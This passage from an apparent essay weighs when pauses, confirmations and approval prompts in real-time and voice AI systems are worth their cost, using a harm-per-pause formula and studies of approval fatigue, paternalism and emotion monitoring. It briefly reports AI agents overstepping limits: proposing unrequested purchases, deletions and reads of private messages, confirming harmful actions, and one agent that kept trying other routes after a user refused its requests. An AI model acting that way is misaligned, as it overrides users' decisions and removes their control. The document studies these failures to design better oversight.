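A pause is likely to be harder on people who rely on voice because they have difficulty using a screen or keyboard. Those who can't see the screen can't follow an on-screen countdown, and an unexplained silence leaves them guessing whether the system is still on. For those who find speaking tiring, a second confirmation is more of a burden than an extra tap would be for someone else. People in this group also can't just switch to typing if they find the delay intolerable. Announcing the pause would solve the problem of unexplained silence but not the others.

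A longer wait before the system decides that a user has finished speaking could help some people. A person who stutters or needs time to form words may stop for two seconds in the middle of a sentence, and a system that treats 800 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn will keep cutting them off. Mukherjee and colleagues say that their agent adapts to speech difficulty and can handle slurred speech, but they report no separate results for disabled patients. A user who needs more time to speak may still want an immediate answer, so a single setting for "slower" conversation would give them the time they need but also delay the reply unnecessarily.

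## When is a pause worth its cost in a real-time AI system?

A pause delays everyone who triggers it, and most of those people weren't about to do anything harmful. To judge whether a pause is worthwhile, a designer needs to know how many people it delays for each harm it prevents, and how much each delay affects them.

### How many pauses does it take to avert one harm?

Suppose a voice assistant handles N conversations and pauses the ones that show signs of risk. The pauses are worth it if

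N × r × d × p × (1 − s) × H > N × [r × d + (1 − r) × f] × c

The left side is the harm averted, and the right side is the cost of all the pauses. The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of conversations that would lead to harm without a pause | 1 in 1,000 |
| d | Share of those that the system detects | 80% |
| f | Share of all other conversations that it flags by mistake | 2% |
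| p | Share of detected harms that a pause prevents | 10% |
| s | Share of those that happen elsewhere instead (displacement) | 25% |
| H | Damage done by one harm | – |
| c | Average cost of one pause | – |

In a million conversations, the sums are:

Risky conversations paused: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800

Other conversations paused: 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980

Harms averted: 800 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 60

Pauses per harm averted: 20,780 ÷ 60 ≈ 346

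The pause is worth it if one harm is more than 346 times as bad as one pause. If each pause only delays someone by ten seconds, 346 of them add up to about 58 minutes. Losing your savings is far worse than that, but a mildly rude text may not be.

Someone who urgently needs help can lose much more than ten seconds to a pause. If more than one pause in 346 causes a harm as serious as those the pauses are meant to prevent, they do more harm than good, even without counting the annoyance.

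The example also assumes that every risky conversation would have ended in harm. If only one in five would have, the system averts 12 harms instead of 60 and needs about 1,700 pauses for each.

### False alarms matter more than missed cases

Changing one number at a time shows where improvements would help most.

| Change to the example | Pauses | Harms averted | Pauses per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
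| None | 20,780 | 60 | 346 |
| The system detects every risky conversation | 20,980 | 75 | 280 |
| No displacement | 20,780 | 80 | 260 |
| A pause prevents 20% of harms | 20,780 | 120 | 173 |
| False alarms fall from 2% to 0.2% | 2,798 | 60 | 47 |
| Only 1 in 10,000 conversations is risky | 20,078 | 6 | 3,346 |

Perfect detection improves the ratio only slightly, because 96% of the pauses fall on people who were never at risk. Cutting false alarms improves it most, but this only reduces the burden of the pauses and doesn't avert more harms. If that burden is already small, making each pause more effective would help more.

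A 2% false-alarm rate is realistic for text. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports a filter that detected 96.7% of the suicide-related examples in its test and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. Its alarms were correct 87.5% of the time, but more than a tenth of the test examples involved suicide. If only one conversation in 1,000 did, about 4% of the filter's alarms would be correct.

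The rate of risky moments depends on whether the system counts users or messages. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages do. About 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. One in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for a person over a week, but for a system that decides whether to pause after each message, the rate is closer to the last row of the table. These figures don't cover angry messages or rash payments, which are probably more common.

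The number of cases a detector misses is hard to measure. For *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of 20,000 real mental-health conversations with an AI, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 to set an upper limit on the rate of missed cases. A sample of that size can't set the limit below 3 ÷ 600, or 0.5%. That is five times the rate of risky conversations in the example, so finding no missed cases in a sample of 600 wouldn't show whether the detector catches every risky conversation or none.

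### Every reply, signs of risk, or acts that can't be undone

A designer can put a pause before every reply, after signs of risk, or before an act that the user can't take back, such as a payment or a sent message. To compare these options, suppose each conversation has ten replies, 20,000 of the million conversations lead to one irreversible act each, and half of the 1,000 harms happen through such an act. As before, a pause prevents a tenth of harms, but a quarter of the harms prevented happen elsewhere instead.

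| When the system pauses | Pauses | Harms averted | Pauses per harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every reply | 10,000,000 | 75 | 133,333 |
| On signs of risk | 20,780 | 60 | 346 |
| Before every irreversible act | 20,000 | 37.5 | 533 |
| Before an irreversible act, on signs of risk | 790 | 30 | 26 |

Pausing before every reply is hard to justify. It delays replies in emergencies too, and on a voice call a pause of even a second or two can sound like a fault. In Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, the law professor Brett Frischmann argues for friction in AI systems but points out that nobody wants speed bumps every five yards.

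Pausing when there are signs of risk can address harms that happen within the conversation, such as a chatbot encouraging someone's delusion. But a delay may be the wrong response. In 2025 OpenAI began routing conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report that in October, once a faster model handled such conversations equally well, the company switched to it so people would get help sooner. The slower models had been useful because they gave better answers, and the delay was only a drawback.

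A detector can also trigger a change in the reply instead of a pause. False alarms then do much less harm, because a user who still gets an ordinary reply loses nothing. OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which give ChatGPT context about risks that emerge over several messages. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

Pausing before irreversible acts averts fewer harms in this example, but it doesn't require guessing anyone's mood, because the system can detect when it is about to send money. The last row shows the most promising option, which is to look for signs of risk only when such an act is pending. This causes 96% fewer pauses than looking everywhere and still averts half as many harms, assuming the detector works equally well in both settings.

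The system's rules should determine which acts need a pause, because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks for the user) may not recognize that an act is harmful, and then it won't ask the user about it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate apps and websites. Agents using DeepSeek models opened a page containing the fact that made an action harmful, yet confirmed the action in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared.

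### Do people read what they approve?

Many agents already pause for permission before they act. There is now some evidence on how carefully people review these requests, and it isn't encouraging for a system that asks often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" to describe people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so users could approve that many without being careless. The company therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

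Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If pauses in conversation lost effectiveness at the same rate, the number of pauses needed to avert one harm would rise from about 200 to almost 700. False alarms would then make the next pause less effective, as well as delaying calm people.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. But real users paid more attention to some requests than others. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them, perhaps because plans are easier to understand than commands and come up less often.

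People without a software background did better in an experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants had to approve every action. Others first set rules for whether spending, sending, deleting and reading private information were always allowed, needed approval or were forbidden.

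| Action beyond the task | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 100% |
| Buy $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |
| Read bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
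| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Approving an unrequested action wasn't always a mistake, since calling the airport might be helpful and someone may want the insurance once they think of it. Even so, when people had to review everything, they refused most of the unrequested actions and did much better than Anthropic's testers. These reviewers saw plain descriptions of what would happen, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

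Surprisingly, people with their own rules approved more. This is partly because they weren't asked about actions they had set to "never". But even counting those as refusals, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead in this group. Participants had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, so they had put off most of the decisions. Perhaps having set rules made them feel protected. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

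A third group saw only ten approval requests because an automated reviewer let the other eight actions through. They still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, so having fewer requests didn't make them more careful. Approval fatigue doesn't explain mistakes in the first ten requests, though it may be the main problem after 50.

People are also poor judges of how careful they are being. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers review an agent's code, which sometimes contained a hidden defect. The programmers missed 43 of 71 defects, and in 79% of the misses they were highly confident that the code was right. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that a forced delay would have helped, because finding and fixing a defect also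 takes time.

A visible failure made programmers more alert, but perhaps only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when correct code came in between. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a warning should come immediately before the decision that matters.

Some prompts fail because they don't give users the information they need to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some reports in both groups. If an agent asks to run a setup script without showing what the script will delete, more time to look at the request won't help the user decide.

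A real-time system should ask for confirmation rarely, and when it does, it should say what the action will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests stronger warnings or extra confirmation for actions whose consequences are hard to reverse. It also describes an agent that kept trying other ways after a user refused several of its requests. A refusal should therefore block the outcome, not just one route to it.

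*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that users of commercial agents often have to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they can barely control. Anthropic chose the automated reviewer and extended it to most Claude apps in October 2026, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This approach seems right if the automated reviewer catches far more than people do and people keep the final say over the few actions that matter most to them.

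Some checks save time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that places checks where they should minimize the total time people spend confirming, finding errors and redoing work. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.54% less time with checks along the way than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the checks along the way. But a check placed to save time could still come too late to stop an agent from sending money.

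All this evidence concerns people catching an agent's mistakes, whereas the woman who is furious with her brother means what she says. A better design for her may be to hold the message for an hour and let her cancel it at any time before it goes out. If she still wants to send it, she loses only an hour. However, she may not get around to canceling, which is also a problem with cooling-off periods. Making her confirm the message later would probably stop more messages, including some that she was right to send.

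### Is a pause paternalistic?

A pause that protects people from their own choices is paternalistic, and some of them will know better than the designer what they want. The standard reply is *Regulation for Conservatives* (2003), in which the economist Colin Camerer and colleagues defend "asymmetric paternalism", meaning measures that greatly help people who are making a mistake and burden everyone else only slightly.

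A ten-second pause before a large payment fits that description for most people, but a four-day hold on a house deposit does not. The average burden can also hide an unfair distribution. False alarms aren't random, so someone who swears affectionately or jokes about death might trigger a pause every day. In the example, the 19,980 false alarms could fall on 19,980 people once each or on a few hundred people repeatedly. The formula gives the same result for both cases, but the second is much harder to defend.

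Another defense applies when the harm falls on someone else. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein generally accepts that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but he adds that nudges aren't enough when people's choices hurt others. By that reasoning, the woman should be able to skip a pause before buying herself an expensive coat. There is a stronger case for an enforced pause before she threatens her brother, because stopping her from hurting him isn't paternalism.

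Pausing only angry messages delays fewer messages than pausing all of them, but it interferes more with what people can say. Frischmann and Susan Benesch of Harvard have proposed treating friction as a content-neutral rule, like existing limits on when and where people may speak. A short delay on every message would meet that standard, but a delay only on angry messages would not, because the system has to judge what each message says.

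Users should at least know that a pause is happening and why. When OpenAI began sending sensitive messages to different models, Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked (reposted in Willison, 2025). But users may not realize there is anything to ask about. If the system told them about a pause unprompted, they could also object when the pause was wrong.

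### Who benefits from the delay?

Friction that benefits a company but harms its users is often called sludge. A subscription that takes one tap to start and a phone call to cancel is a typical example. Companies can describe sludge as a safeguard, as when a chatbot service asks users to think again before they delete their account.

The formula helps to separate safeguards from sludge because using it means stating which harm the delay prevents and who would suffer it. If the delay only prevents a loss of company revenue, it is sludge. Another sign of sludge is a ten-second wait that shows an advertisement or that users can pay to skip, since this gives the company a reason to trigger more pauses than safety requires.

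Approval prompts can also come too late to protect people from manipulative design, because the website may have already steered the agent to a bad deal. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites designed to mislead customers. Supervision helped, partly because people often stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and often missed what it did. OpenAI's agent Operator asked for approval before placing an order, but some users were frustrated that it had already chosen the product. One wanted to see the three best options first.

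A more basic reason for companies to avoid useful pauses is that people like speed. OpenAI shortened one model's thinking time in January 2026 because it had seen that users prefer faster responses. Thinking time isn't a safety pause, but the same preference would count against one. OpenAI kept a longer setting for people who want it, which is a good solution for difficult questions. It wouldn't help much with impulsive acts, since someone in a hot state is unlikely to choose it.

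A company's own calculation also leaves out much of the benefit. If one in 500 people whom the system pauses switches to a faster rival, the company in the example loses about 42 customers and averts 60 harms. It can see the lost customers in its accounts, but it doesn't know whom the pause protected and may not have had to pay for the harm. Those who leave may also include the people most determined to act, who would then do so through the rival, much as some gun buyers may cross a state border to avoid a waiting period.

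A rule that covers every company would remove the advantage a rival gains by skipping the pause. It would also help to make companies pay for some of the harm, as Britain does by requiring banks to reimburse scam victims. Lawmakers then wouldn't have to specify the length of a pause, and companies could choose a better detector or a phone call instead. But liability works only for harms that someone can measure and trace to the company, so it could cover a stolen payment but not a quarrel with a brother.

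### Listening for anger

Voice gives a system more signs of a hot state than text does, such as shouting, crying or fast speech. In 2024 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's advanced voice mode picks up on non-verbal cues, including how fast someone is talking. Using such cues to trigger a pause would be a small technical step, but the system would have to assess the emotions of everyone who speaks to it.

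The formula above leaves out that cost, because it counts only the people who get a pause. Suppose being monitored for emotion bothers people only a tenth as much as a pause does. For a million conversations, that adds the equivalent of 100,000 pauses:

(20,780 + 100,000) ÷ 60 ≈ 2,013 per harm averted

Even a mild dislike of monitoring therefore makes the system almost six times as costly. Some people wouldn't mind being monitored, but others would mind a lot, especially if the company kept the results or used them to sell things. An assistant in a car would also monitor passengers who never agreed to it.

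It is also unclear how well such detection would work. A person may speak loudly because the road is noisy, or make a threat in a calm voice. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, heart and breathing data from a smartwatch didn't reveal when programmers were missing defects, and eye tracking wasn't reliable either. The experiment concerned attention rather than anger, but it gives reason not to assume that bodily signals show what someone is thinking.

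A company could better protect users' privacy by analyzing the voice on the user's device, deleting the result immediately and asking for consent first. It could also skip emotion detection for payments and messages. The amount, the recipient and the words of the message are often better signs of danger than the speaker's tone, and the system already needs them to carry out the request.
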